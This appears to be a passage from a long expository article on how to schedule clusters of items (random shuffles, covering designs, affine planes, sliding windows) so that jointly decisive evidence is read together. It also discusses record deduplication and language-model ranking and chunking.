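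For a 95% chance, x is 2.97, and the formula gives about 9,848 clusters, or 394 rounds of 25. Reshuffled partitions need slightly fewer rounds, 387, because the 25 clusters in a round never overlap. Clusters drawn separately can contain the same pair twice, and they also leave some items with more readings than others. The theorem is about separately drawn clusters in a very large corpus, but the close agreement and the check on the union bound suggest that the difference is unimportant here.

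Godbole and Janson emphasise how suddenly the chance of covering every pair rises as rounds are added. In the running example, the Poisson approximation puts that chance at 5% after 283 rounds, 50% after 320 and 95% after 387. A computer can check a schedule for missing pairs before reading begins, so a reviewer could draw a schedule of 320 rounds, redraw it if any pair is missing, and expect to need two attempts. Sarkar and colleagues build some of their test plans this way. The final schedule is certain to cover every pair, and it uses 67 fewer rounds than an unchecked schedule needs for a 95% chance. But at 250 rounds only about 1 schedule in 47,000 is complete, and at 200 rounds a typical schedule misses 76 pairs, so redrawing is hopeless.

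Even 283 rounds is far above the minimum of 26. The counting minimum is always 1/p rounds, and the every-set guarantee multiplies it by roughly ln(M/δ), which is 15 for pairs and 20 for triples. Much better plans must exist, at least for very large corpora, because Rödl proved in 1985 that for fixed k and m the smallest possible covering gets as close as one likes to the counting minimum as N grows (recounted in Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues, 1995, *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*). A random selection of so few clusters is very unlikely to be such a covering, as Godbole and Janson point out, so finding one takes planning.

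Ensuring that every pair meets a second time takes far fewer additional rounds than ensuring the first meeting. *Threshold Progressions in a Variety of Covering and Packing Contexts* (2018) extends the random threshold to plans that cover every set several times. In the running example, 463 rounds give a 95% chance that every pair meets at least twice, only 76 more than for one meeting, because by then most pairs have already met many times. The second meeting is useful if a reviewer may overlook a connection the first time. Making all pairs meet about equally often takes far more rounds. By an argument adapted from *Balanced Families of Perfect Hash Functions and Their Applications* (Alon and Gutner, 2008), about 2,900 rounds are enough to make it likely that every pair meets between half and twice as often as the average.

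### When the probability holds

These probabilities hold whatever the items contain, but only if the shuffle is independent of the evidence. Several ordinary practices break that independence.

The reviewers should fix the corpus before drawing the shuffles. Someone who can add or reorder items after seeing the schedule can put two items that matter only together in places that never share a cluster. A schedule of 77 rounds leaves about 9,500 such pairs of places. Finding such places for three items is trivial, because 90% of all triples of places never share a cluster in 77 rounds.

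For the same reason, nobody who can influence the corpus should be able to see or predict the schedule beforehand. Burjons and Rossmanith use an argument that shows how easily an opponent who knows the schedule could keep items from being read together. Suppose each reading covers half of the items. The opponent picks an item that at least half of the readings leave out. Among the readings that include it, they pick a second item that at least half leave out, and so on. If there are fewer than 2^k readings, none will contain all k items after k choices. Keeping the schedule secret offers no protection if its random seed (the number from which a program generates its shuffles) is easy to guess, such as today's date.

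Each round also needs its own shuffle. A program that restarts from the same seed every round repeats the same partition, and 77 copies of one partition still give the pair only a 1 in 26 chance of being read together.

The organisers must also keep the schedule they draw, whichever items it separates. A random schedule of 77 rounds has a 4.9% chance of never putting the camera and door entries together. Somebody who wants them apart could therefore find such a schedule after about 20 draws on average, and it would look as random as the others. To prevent this, the organisers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the ordered corpus and name the shuffling program, then take the seed from a public lottery held later. If they record all of this, an auditor can regenerate every cluster. Redrawing to remove uncovered pairs is harmless if the rule is fixed in advance and uses only item numbers,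 because it can't favour particular content.

The record also lets an auditor look up whether the camera and door entries share a cluster anywhere in the schedule. The 95% is only the probability, before the draw, that a pair will share a cluster at least once.

### Reusing one plan

A plan drawn properly at random can still cause trouble if the reviewers reuse it, because it misses the same pairs every time. Suppose the store-room's log has the same layout every month, with the camera report always item 112 and the door report always item 480. The manager draws 77 shuffles in January and reuses them every month. If items 112 and 480 are one of the 9,500 uncovered pairs, the two reports will never share a cluster. Fresh shuffles each month would also cover 95% of pairs on average, but the chance of missing this pair in both January and February would be only 0.24%.

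A fixed plan that covers every set has no such gap, and opponents gain nothing by learning it. The gap arises when a fixed plan is incomplete, but in some problems complete plans require too many groupings. *Combinatorial Pair Testing* (2013), on identifying unproductive members of a group by testing people in pairs, finds that no deterministic plan fixed in advance is efficient, while repeated random pairings succeed with high probability in many fewer tests.

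### Avoiding pairs that have already met

Independent shuffles put some of the same pairs together again. In the second round, about 288 of the 7,500 pairs that share a cluster also shared one in the first. If later shuffles avoided all such repeats, every round would add 7,500 new pairs. Thirteen rounds would then cover 50% of pairs instead of 40%, and 26 rounds would cover all of them instead of 64%.

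If no pair is grouped together more than once, the rounds are not independent, so 1 − (1 − p)^R doesn't apply. The chance that a given pair has been grouped together after R rounds is instead R/26, provided the items are assigned to places in the plan at random. Without random assignment, R/26 is only an average over pairs. Anyone who has seen two items together also knows that they won't be grouped together again, so if new items can still enter the corpus, the organisers must keep past clusters secret as well as future ones.

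Avoiding repeats requires a systematic method. Waiting for a random shuffle without repeats is impractical even in the second round, when 288 repeats are typical, and badly chosen early rounds may leave no repeat-free round later. The reviewers also need to keep track of the rounds they have used. Berend and Sher's results imply that if all the pairs could be sorted into 26 repeat-free rounds, and the reviewers picked one of the 26 at random each time, they would need about 100 rounds on average to use them all. That is fewer than the 326 needed with fresh shuffles, but more than the 26 needed if they keep track and run each round once.

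For triples, repeat-free rounds have almost no advantage over independent shuffles. After 26 rounds, 3.7% of triples have shared a cluster with repeat-free rounds, compared with 3.6% with independent shuffles. The difference is small because independent shuffles seldom repeat a triple so early.

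## Can a planned schedule of clusters do better than chance?

A planned schedule can put every pair of the 625 items in the same cluster exactly once in 26 rounds, whereas independent shuffles need 387 rounds for a 95% chance of covering every pair. The schedule can be constructed directly, without a search, from elementary geometry by treating items as points and clusters as lines. A similar plan for triples takes 806 rounds, compared with about 14,400 for shuffles.

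### Covering designs and Steiner systems

A covering design is a family of equal-sized clusters in which every set of k items lies inside at least one cluster. Mathematicians describe it by three numbers (v, k, t), which correspond to N, m and k here, so a (5, 3, 2) covering has five items, clusters of three, and pairs to cover. Gordon and Stinson, in *Coverings*, give this one:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}

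All ten pairs appear. Three clusters would not be enough, because each cluster of three items holds only three pairs, for a total of nine. Four clusters hold 12 pairs, and the two extra are both repeats of items 2 and 3, which appear together three times.

A Steiner system is a covering without any such waste, in which every set of k items lies in exactly one cluster. A small example for pairs has seven items and seven clusters of three:

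{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Each of the 21 pairs appears once, and each item is read three times. But any two of these clusters share an item, so no two can belong to the same round. A plan can therefore cover every pair exactly once and still be impossible to run in rounds.

### The fewest readings that could be enough

Consider the camera entry from the store-room example. It belongs to C(N − 1, k − 1) different sets of k items, and each cluster that includes it covers C(m − 1, k − 1) of them. The same is true of any other item, so every item needs at least this many readings:

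readings per item ≥ C(N − 1, k − 1) / C(m − 1, k − 1)

In the running example, each item needs at least 624/24 = 26 readings for pairs. For triples, the figure is 194,376/276, or about 704.3, which rounds up to 705 readings.

The Schönheim bound improves on this by rounding up at every stage instead of only at the end. Horsley and Singh (2017) derive it in a few lines in *New lower bounds for t-coverings*. For triples, the argument starts with two items, such as the camera and door entries. Each of the 623 other items must appear with both of them in some cluster, and a cluster that holds both has 23 places left. Since 623/23 is about 27.1, at least 28 clusters must contain both entries.

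The camera entry must share at least 28 clusters with each of the 624 other items, which makes 17,472 meetings. One cluster supplies 24 of those meetings, so at least 728 clusters contain the camera entry. The whole plan then needs at least 625 × 728 / 25 = 18,200 clusters. In general, with ⌈ ⌉ meaning "round up",

number of clusters ≥ ⌈ (N/m) × ⌈ (N − 1)/(m − 1) × … ⌈ (N − k + 1)/(m − k + 1) ⌉ … ⌉ ⌉

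For pairs of the 625 items there is nothing to round, so the bound stays at 650 clusters.

For some corpora, no plan reaches the bound. Fisher proved in 1940 that if every pair shares exactly one cluster, and no cluster holds the whole corpus, there must be at least as many clusters as items. With 55 items in clusters of ten, both bounds are 33 clusters, and a plan with only 33 would have to put every pair together exactly once. Fisher's theorem rules this out because such a plan needs at least 55 clusters.

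### Lines on a grid

The 26-round schedule is easiest to understand from a smaller version with nine items in clusters of three. The items form a square, with 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. The columns are x = 0, 1, 2 from the left, and the rows are y = 0, 1, 2 from the top.

A cluster is a line on this grid. The line with slope a and starting row b contains the items for which y is the remainder when ax + b is divided by 3. With slope 1, for example, the line goes down one row for each column to the right. Starting from item 1, it passes through items 5 and 9. Starting from item 4, it passes through item 8 and then wraps around to the top of the grid at item 3.

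| Round | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Slope 0 (rows) | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} |
| Slope 1 | {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 8} |
| Slope 2 | {1, 6, 8}, {2, 4, 9}, {3, 5, 7} |
| Vertical (columns) | {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8}, {3, 6, 9} |

Lines with the same slope never cross, so each slope gives a complete round. Two items in the same column meet only in the vertical round. Two items in different columns meet when the slope multiplied by the difference in columns equals the difference in rows. Because 3 is prime, exactly one slope does this, and it determines the starting row. Every pair therefore meets exactly once. Mathematicians call this arrangement an affine plane of order 3.

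The recipe works for any prime m, and schedules m² items in clusters of m over m + 1 rounds. Clusters of 25 need one repair, because 25 isn't prime. In arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 25, 5 × 5 equals 0, so division by 5 fails. No slope then joins two items that are five columns and one row apart, while five slopes join two items that are five columns apart in the same row. Without the repair, the schedule still has 26 rounds of full clusters, but 25,000 pairs, or 12.8% of the total, never share a cluster.

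Using a finite field fixes this. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which division by anything except zero works. The field with 25 elements consists of all expressions a + bw, where a and b are remainders after division by 5 and w is a new symbol whose square is 2. No remainder has that square, just as no real number has the square −1. Finite fields exist for every prime power, such as 23, 25, 27 and 29. Nobody has found an affine plane of any other order, such as 24 or 26.

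*New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) includes these planes in a general theorem on coverings from finite geometry. For the running example, the theorem gives 650 clusters of 25, which equals the lower bound. Each set of parallel lines forms one round, making 26 rounds. The original split, with the camera entry in cluster 5 and the door entry in cluster 20, can be the slope-0 round. If the number 5b + a stands for a + bw and the rounds run in order of slope, the two entries share a cluster in the 23rd round.

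Reviewers who stop the plan early still benefit. Because no pair repeats, 25 rounds with randomly placed items give any given pair a 96% chance of meeting, slightly better than 77 independent shuffles. Running the whole plan twice brings every pair together exactly twice in 52 rounds, whereas random grouping needs 463 rounds for 95% assurance that every pair meets at least twice.

### Schoolgirls, golfers and complete rounds

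A design is resolvable if its clusters can be sorted into rounds, with every item in exactly one cluster per round. Reviewers can then stop after any round, and all items will have been read the same number of times.

The best-known resolvable design began as a puzzle in 1850, when the mathematician Thomas Kirkman asked how fifteen schoolgirls could walk in rows of three on seven successive days without any two walking together twice. Each girl has 14 companions and walks with two of them a day, so in any solution she walks with each companion exactly once. Solutions exist, and in the 1960s mathematicians proved that similar schedules exist for 9, 15, 21, 27 and so on, adding six each time.

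The social golfer problem generalises the puzzle to other group sizes. In the original version, posted to an internet newsgroup in 1998, 32 golfers play weekly in groups of four for as many weeks as possible without any two sharing a group twice. Each golfer has 31 possible partners and plays with three each week, so the limit is ten weeks. Miller, Valkov and Abel (2025) explain how a known design achieves this in *Combinatorial solutions to the Social Golfer Problem*.

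Miller and colleagues also give two schedules for groups of four, which show that whether every pair can meet without repeats depends on the number of players. With 28 players, nine rounds bring every pair together once. With 24 players, at most seven rounds are possible without repeating a pair. Those rounds cover 252 of the 276 pairs, and each player still has two people they never meet.

Reviewers looking for a decisive pair would rather repeat some pairs than miss any, unlike golfers, who accept missed pairs to avoid repeats. The reviewers therefore want a resolvable covering. Gordon and Stinson give one for 24 items in groups of four that covers all 276 pairs in eight rounds, with 12 repeated meetings.

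Sometimes the gap is wider. For 36 items in clusters of six, the counting bound is seven rounds, but no seven-round schedule exists. The reason involves Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and every column. If the items are arranged in a square grid, its rows form the clusters for one round and its columns form those for a second. Each Latin square laid over the grid gives another round, in which items under the same symbol form a cluster. These rounds avoid repeating pairs only if the squares are mutually orthogonal, meaning that any two symbols, one from each square, coincide in exactly one cell. For an m × m grid where m is a prime power, there are m − 1 such squares, enough to complete the schedule. For m = 6, no two Latin squares are orthogonal, so this method stops after three rounds.

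A theorem of Haemers, which Gordon and Stinson report, states that every resolvable covering of the pairs with c clusters per round needs at least c + 1 rounds. This is because, with N = cm items in clusters of m, (N − 1)/(m − 1) is always more than c. c + 1 rounds are enough only if c divides m and an affine plane of order c exists. No plane of order 6 exists, so 36 items in sixes need at least eight rounds.

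The condition that c divides m means that larger clusters can reuse a smaller plane. If the reviewers can handle about 50 items at a time, they can divide the 625 items into 169 groups of three or four and treat each group as one point in the plane of order 13. Each round then has 13 clusters, averaging 48 items, and 14 rounds cover every pair.

A corpus rarely has exactly m² items, but the organisers can take a larger plan and leave places empty. For 600 items, they would delete all 25 places of one cluster from the 625-item plan. The round that contained that cluster then has 24 clusters of 25, and the other 25 rounds have 25 clusters of 24. Every remaining pair still meets exactly once. For 630 items, the plane of order 25 is too small. The next plane, of order 27, takes 28 rounds, with clusters that average just over 23 items and never exceed 27.

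### Plans for triples

The geometric plan for triples uses four dimensions instead of two. Each of the 625 items has its own set of four coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to 4 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). The clusters are the planes in this space, each containing 25 items. Because 5 is prime, the planes can be calculated using ordinary remainders after division by 5.

Three items that don't lie on one line determine a single plane, so they share exactly one cluster, while three items on a line share 31. By the theorem of Gordon and colleagues, there are 20,150 planes, which divide into 806 rounds of 25 parallel planes. No plan can use fewer than 728 readings per item, so this one, with 806, is at most 11% longer than necessary. It also brings every pair together 31 times, which would help a reviewer catch decisive pairs missed at first.

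An inversive plane puts every triple of items together in exactly one cluster. It is modeled on the circles on a sphere, where any three points lie on exactly one circle. Points stand for items and circles for clusters. If a finite field with q elements replaces the real numbers, the sphere has q² + 1 points and q(q² + 1) circles, each with q + 1 points. With q = 25, this gives 626 items in 25 × 626 = 15,650 clusters of 26, and each item is read 650 times. The tables of Gordon and Stinson have entries that match this formula for q = 3, 4 and 5: 30 clusters for 10 items in fours, 68 for 17 items in fives, and 130 for 26 items in sixes. All three equal the counting bound.

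For the running example, the organisers can leave one of the 626 places empty. The 650 clusters that contained this place shrink to 25 items and form the affine plane of order 25, so they cover every pair by themselves. The other 15,000 clusters keep 26 items. Allowing one more item per cluster reduces the readings per item from 806 to 650, but the full inversive plane can't be divided into complete rounds because 626 isn't a multiple of 26.

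Exact plans for triples in complete rounds are hard to find even for small numbers. In 1850, James Joseph Sylvester asked whether Kirkman's fifteen girls could walk out for 13 weeks, with every pair together once a week and every trio together once in the whole period. R. H. F. Denniston published a solution in 1974 that took a computer seven hours to find.

### Unions of small groups

One construction works for any corpus, any k, and any cluster size m of at least k, and it doesn't need finite fields. It divides the corpus into groups of at most m/k items and makes a cluster from every union of k groups. Any k items lie in at most k groups, so at least one cluster contains them all.

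Gordon and Stinson include a small example, although they list it only as an optimal covering. Six items are split into the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and the three combinations of two groups cover all 15 pairs of items. When each cluster holds half the corpus, it is also optimal to divide the corpus into quarters and review all six combinations of two quarters.

In the running example, groups of 12 give clusters of 24. The 625 items form 53 groups, one of them nearly empty, and each group is paired with every other group once. Each item is therefore read 52 times, twice the minimum. As in a league where 53 teams all play each other, the schedule takes 53 rounds, with one group left out of each. Most of the waste comes from items in the same group, which are read together 52 times.

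This waste grows quickly with k. The groups shrink to 8 items for triples and to 6 for sets of four. The table gives the readings per item for the 625 items in clusters of at most 25.

| Plan | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schönheim bound (no plan can use fewer) | 26 | 728 | 20,436 |
| Affine geometry | 26 | 806 | – |
| Unions of small groups | 52 | 3,003 | 182,104 |
| Random rounds, 95% chance of covering every set | 387 | 14,436 | about 509,000 |

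The same family of geometries can't be used for sets of four at this cluster size, because it would need clusters of 125. The unions still do better than random rounds in every column, and they cover every set.

Some items make sense only together, such as five consecutive log entries. To keep them together, the organisers can divide the corpus into 125 groups of five and put five groups in each cluster. If the groups are points in a three-dimensional grid and each cluster is a line of that grid, every pair of groups shares a cluster within 31 rounds. This is only five more rounds than the plan for single items needs.

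Another option is to start with random rounds and then build clusters for the pairs that have not yet shared one. After 83 random rounds, about 7,500 such pairs remain. Any 12 of them involve at most 24 items and fit into one cluster, so about 630 more clusters cover them all. The total reading equals about 108 rounds instead of 387. A bound by Erdős and Spencer, which Gordon and colleagues cite, guarantees that for any N, m and k some plan needs at most 1 + ln C(m, k) times the counting minimum. For pairs in clusters of 25, that factor is 6.7.

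Greedily choosing each new cluster to cover as many uncovered sets as possible often does much better than such a guarantee. This method produced about 42% of the entries in the tables that Gordon and colleagues compiled for up to 32 items. But their algorithm keeps a list of every possible cluster, and 625 items have about 10^44 possible clusters of 25, so a greedy program could only choose from a small sample of them.

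### What the theorems promise for large corpora

Paul Erdős and Haim Hanani conjectured in 1963 that the best coverings approach the counting minimum as N grows, and Rödl proved it. His proof introduced a method called the nibble, which selects a small random batch of clusters, sets aside the sets they cover, and repeats with the rest. Clusters in a small batch rarely cover the same sets, and the uncovered sets stay evenly spread, so little coverage is wasted until near the end.

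The known results are stronger for pairs. Chee, Colbourn and colleagues (2013) proved in *Covering and packing for pairs* that the smallest covering exceeds the basic lower bound by at most a constant number of clusters, which depends on m but not on N. Caro and Yuster had already claimed an exact formula for large N, but their argument relied on a theorem by Gustavsson whose proof Chee and colleagues couldn't verify. Horsley and Singh note that later work by Peter Keevash implies the exact result that, for large N, the smallest covering matches the Schönheim bound, apart from a known correction of one cluster in certain cases.

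A perfect plan, or Steiner system, can exist only if certain numbers divide evenly. For pairs, N − 1 must be a multiple of m − 1, and N(N − 1) must be a multiple of m(m − 1). The existence conjecture says that these conditions, and similar ones for larger sets, are sufficient when N is large enough. Keevash proved it in 2014. *Refined Absorption* (2025) lists three later proofs, by Glock, Kühn, Lo and Osthus in 2016, by Delcourt and Postle in 2024, and by Keevash later that year.

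Keevash (2024), in *A short proof of the existence of designs*, first reserves a sparse random collection of sets and constructs an "absorber", a collection that can combine with any suitable leftovers to form complete clusters. A nibble then covers nearly everything else. Each set the nibble misses goes into a cluster whose other sets all come from the reserve, and the absorber takes up the unused part of the reserve. The paper improves on earlier estimates of how large N must be and gives an explicit threshold, which for pairs in clusters of 25 is a number with about 36 trillion digits. The theorem therefore does not apply to a corpus of 625 items, or to any corpus that could exist.

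Practical users look up coverings in tables such as the La Jolla repository, whose current page is titled *Covering Designs*. It collects the best known coverings from over a hundred contributors. It covers fewer than 100 items, with clusters of up to 25 and sets of up to eight, and with a few exceptions it lists only plans of up to 100,000 clusters.

These limits exclude the running example, but grouping its items can bring it within them. The 625 items can be divided into 79 groups of at most eight, with three groups in each cluster. A perfect plan exists for 79 points in threes, and it places each group in 39 clusters. Each item is therefore read 39 times, halfway between the counts for the affine plane and the plain union of two groups.

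### Block designs for ranking with language models

*JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) tested planned clusters on language models, but for a different task, in which a model ranks a search engine's many candidate documents by relevance. JointRank divides the documents into overlapping blocks, which correspond to clusters, and has the model rank the documents within each block, processing all the blocks in parallel. It then turns these rankings into comparisons between pairs of documents and combines the comparisons into one overall ranking, usually with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages.

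In one experiment, a simulated ranker put each block in perfect order, so any errors came from the choice of blocks and the way of combining them. There were 55 items in 11 blocks of 10. Dedov scored the results by NDCG@10, which measures how closely the top ten places match the ideal ranking and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best score for each design, averaged over 1,000 trials, was:

| Block design | NDCG@10 |
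|---|---|
| Triangular | 0.87 |
| Equi-replicate | 0.86 |
| Sliding window | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.74 |

The triangular design puts each item in two blocks, with a different pair of blocks for each item. Eleven blocks form 55 pairs, one for each of the 55 items, so every two blocks share exactly one item. The equi-replicate design shuffles the whole list twice, joins the two shuffled lists and cuts them into blocks, which is almost the same as two random rounds. The random design draws each block separately, so on average about six items appear in no block. Most of the improvement over random blocks therefore comes from reading every item equally often, and planning which items appear together adds only 0.01.

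The result was similar for 100 items in 20 blocks of 10. The planned design used the rows and columns of a 10-by-10 grid as its blocks, like the slope-0 and vertical rounds of an affine plane. It scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for equi-replicate blocks.

Dedov also used real search queries from TREC DL-2019, a standard test collection. For each query, the model GPT-4.1 mini ranked 1,000 passages given in shuffled order. With JointRank, the model read them in three random rounds of ten blocks and scored 70.88 (on a scale where 100 is perfect) in 8 seconds. With all 1,000 passages in one prompt, it scored 57.68 in 21 seconds. Some slower methods scored higher than JointRank, and the best, a sliding window, reached 73.50 in 62 seconds. This is evidence that a model may judge several small clusters better than one huge one, but it comes from a single small model from 2025. It also does not support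 planned designs, since the blocks were random.

Three such rounds put only about 27% of the pairs of passages in a common block. That can be enough for ranking because comparisons form chains. If A ranks above B in one block and B ranks above C in another, A should rank above C, even if no block contains both. The blocks therefore have to be connected, so that a chain of overlapping blocks links any two items, but they don't have to cover every pair. (Connection alone may still not settle the full order, and a model's comparisons can contradict each other.)

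Such chains don't work for jointly decisive evidence. If A and B look harmless together, and so do B and C, we can't infer anything about A and C. The triangular design puts only a third of its pairs in a common block, so if its 55 items included one decisive pair at random, those two items would have a two-in-three chance of never sharing a block. Covering every pair would take more than 33 blocks of ten instead of 11.

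## What do sliding and overlapping windows guarantee?

Covering designs treat every pair of items alike, although organisers often have some idea of which items belong together. In the store-room example, the camera failed on the same night that somebody opened the door, so a log sorted by time would probably list the two entries close together. Reviewers could read such a log in overlapping stretches: items 1 to 25, items 13 to 37, items 25 to 49 and so on. Any two entries at most 13 places apart would then always share a cluster, while entries 25 or more places apart never would. Each item would be read about twice.

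### The guarantee and its proof

Each stretch is a *window*. Its width w is the number of items it contains, and the step s is the number of places from one window's start to the next. Here w is 25 and s is 12, so neighbouring windows share w − s = 13 items. The 51st window ends at item 625.

Any set of items whose first and last members lie at most w − s places apart falls entirely inside some window. To prove this, call the position of the first member a and the position of the last member b, and take the latest window that starts at or before a. The next window starts s places later and is already past a, so the chosen window starts no earlier than a − s + 1. It contains w items, so it reaches at least to position a − s + w. If b − a is at most w − s, then b is no further along than that, and the window contains a, b and everything between them. (If there is no next window, the chosen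 one runs to the end of the list and contains b anyway.)

The first and last places in a window are w − 1 apart, so no window can contain a set whose ends are w or more places apart. Between the two limits, a set whose ends are d places apart fits into a window in a fraction (w − d)/s of its possible positions. For d = 20, that is 5/12, or 42%.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of items in the set. Random rounds rarely bring larger sets together, but if all the items lie within 13 places, some window is certain to contain them, whether there are two or ten.

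Plain consecutive blocks of 25 also keep many close pairs together, because they separate two items only when a boundary falls between them. They keep together 96% of pairs one place apart, 80% of those five apart and 48% of those 13 apart. The second reading raises all three figures to 100%.

### What overlap costs when the order is uninformative

Now suppose that the order has nothing to do with the evidence, so the decisive pair is equally likely to be any of the 195,000. The only thing that matters then is how many different pairs the windows contain. A window holds C(w, 2) pairs, but the previous window already contained the C(w − s, 2) pairs among the items they share. The number of new pairs is therefore

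C(w, 2) − C(w − s, 2) = s(2w − s − 1)/2

Each window also adds s new items. Because each pair contains two items, an item shares a window with about 2w − s − 1 others in total and is read about w/s times. With w = 25 and s = 12, it is read about twice and shares a window with about 37 others. Two independent shuffles would group it with about 47.

| Step | Readings per item | Largest guaranteed distance | Pairs covered by windows | Pairs covered by shuffles, for about the same reading |
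|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no overlap) | 1 | none | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 13 places | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 places | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| 1 | 24 | 24 places | 7.5% | 61% |

However small the step, an item can meet only the 24 items on either side of it. With a step of 1, the reviewers read nearly every item 25 times and cover about as many pairs as two shuffles would. The loss is smaller for triples at half overlap, where the windows cover 0.25% and two shuffles cover 0.28%. (A sliding window gave Dedov's best ranking score, but a ranking doesn't require every pair to meet.)

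Overlap is therefore worthwhile only if the order makes decisive items more likely to be close together, and we can calculate how much more likely. The reviewers could instead read the list once in plain blocks and once in a random shuffle, which takes about as much reading as half-overlapping windows. Suppose that a fraction q of decisive pairs lie within 13 places, evenly spread over those distances, and the rest lie at least 25 places apart. The windows catch all the close pairs and none of the others. The blocks catch 72% of the close pairs, and the shuffle then catches 1 in 26 of all the pairs the blocks missed. The two plans catch equally many pairs when q is 1/8. In a random order, 4.1% of pairs lie within 13 places, so the order must roughly triple that figure before overlap becomes the better use of a second reading.

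### Orders that carry information

For some kinds of evidence, sorting by time, author, case number or position in a document can place related items near each other, but each of these orderings also separates other pairs that are just as informative when read together.

| Order | A pair it brings together | A pair it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A camera failure and a door opening on the same night | An invoice in March for servicing a generator, and a survey in October showing that the site never had one |
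| Author | One employee's two conflicting accounts of an evening | Statements by two employees that each of them held the only key that night |
| Case number | A claim for water damage, and a plumber's note in the same file that dates the leak to before the policy began | The same photograph of a dented car in two people's claims |
| Position in a document | A deadline, and an exception to it two lines later | A definition on page 2 that makes "the Company" a subsidiary without assets, and a guarantee by "the Company" on page 90 |

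When entries are sorted by time, the guarantee is still measured in places rather than hours. If the store-room's 625 entries cover a month, 25 places is little more than a day on average. On a busy night, 40 other entries could come between the camera failure and the door opening, and no window would contain both. Organisers can avoid this by measuring the windows in hours, since the proof works the same way. Two-day windows that start a day apart catch any two events within a day of each other, but a busy window may hold too many entries for one reviewer. A thief who knows about the windows can still evade either version by disabling the camera several days early.

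Sorting by author or case number groups the items but doesn't order them within each group. If one employee wrote 60 memos, sorting by author puts them in a row, but the first and the fortieth never share a window of 25. The organisers need a second key, such as date or subject, to decide which memos are neighbours. Overlapping windows also combine one author's last items with the next author's first, even though the two authors may be connected only by the alphabetical order of their surnames.

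### Sorting by several keys in turn

Database researchers faced a similar problem when companies bought mailing lists and had to find records that described the same person. Comparing every pair of records was too slow, and misspellings meant that matching records were often not identical. Hernández and Stolfo (1995), in *The Merge/Purge Problem for Large Databases*, described and tested the sorted-neighbourhood method, which has three steps:

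1. Create a key for each record from parts of its fields, such as the last name, the first letter of the first name and six digits of the social security number.
2. Sort the records by that key.
3. Slide a window of w records down the list, one record at a time, and compare each record that enters with the w − 1 before it.

A program of 26 rules decided whether two records matched. One rule accepted records with the same last name and address if the first names differed only slightly.

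The step is 1, which would be wasteful for human reviewers, who would have to reread the other 24 items each time the window moved. The program doesn't repeat its earlier comparisons, so a small step adds no extra work.

The method can miss a match when an error at the start of the key sorts the two records far apart. If a clerk types 913456782 instead of 193456782, sorting by social security number separates the records, although sorting by name may still place them side by side. Hernández and Stolfo therefore ran several passes with different keys and combined the results. They also applied transitive closure, which treats records A and C as a match if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C never shared a window.

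They tested this on an artificial database with a million original records and 423,644 duplicates containing realistic errors. The three passes sorted the records by last name, first name and street address.

| Method | Duplicate pairs found |
|---|---|
| One pass, with any of the three keys | 50–70% |
| Three passes, combined by transitive closure | almost 90% |

Widening the window from 2 records to 50 improved a single pass only slightly. In a smaller database of 13,751 records, three passes with windows of 10 found 93.4% of the duplicates in 56.5 seconds. A single pass with a window of 52 took about as long and found between 73% and 80%. To find more than 93%, a single pass needed a window of over 7,000 records, about half the database, and more than 80 minutes.

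These results depend on a good order. In the large database, a window of 50 compares only about 1 in 14,500 of the trillion possible pairs, so the same number of pairs chosen at random would have included almost none of the duplicates. But the three keys tended to miss the same duplicates. If their misses had been independent, three passes that each found 60% would together have found about 94%, even without the closure step. Hernández and Stolfo inspected the pairs that all three passes had missed and judged that most would be hard for a person to identify without more information.

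Reviewers looking for jointly decisive items could also use several orders, reading the corpus in blocks sorted by time, then by author, then by site, and so reading each item three times. Sorting by time would bring together the two statements about the only key, and sorting by site could do the same for the papers about the generator. Transitive closure doesn't work here, for the same reason that chains of comparisons in ranking don't. Hernández and Stolfo don't report how much of their improvement came from closure, so we can't tell how much would remain without it.

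Duplicates are also unusually easy to bring together by sorting, because they're versions of the same record and usually agree in most fields. The camera and door entries may share only a date. Even for duplicates, *On the complexity of sorted neighborhood* shows that getting the best performance from the method involves an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a fast way to solve every case exactly.

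In the same database work, Hernández and Stolfo used the w − s guarantee to divide the sorted list among several processors. They repeated w − 1 records at each boundary. If each processor receives M records, neighbouring fragments start M − (w − 1) places apart. By the proof above, both records in any pair up to w − 1 places apart lie together in at least one fragment, so dividing the list loses no comparisons.

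*When Does Overlap Help?* (2026) applies a related idea to the memory of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Its system groups past steps by the tool used and by the people or things involved, and a step can belong to several groups. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, steps that held relevant evidence belonged to 2.16 groups on average, compared with 0.87 when groups couldn't overlap. The agent has more ways to find a step that belongs to more groups, but two relevant steps may still share no group.

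### Do overlapping chunks help language models?

Many programs use overlapping windows for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits documents into chunks, finds the chunks that best match a question and passes them to a language model. A survey, *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), gives a typical overlap of 10–25% of a chunk. The overlap is meant to avoid cutting a relevant passage in two. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes that overlapping chunks by half makes such cuts less likely but doubles the size of the index.

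If chunks of 256 tokens overlap by 32, every passage of up to 33 tokens lies whole in at least one chunk. Without overlap, chunk boundaries would cut about one in eight 33-token passages.

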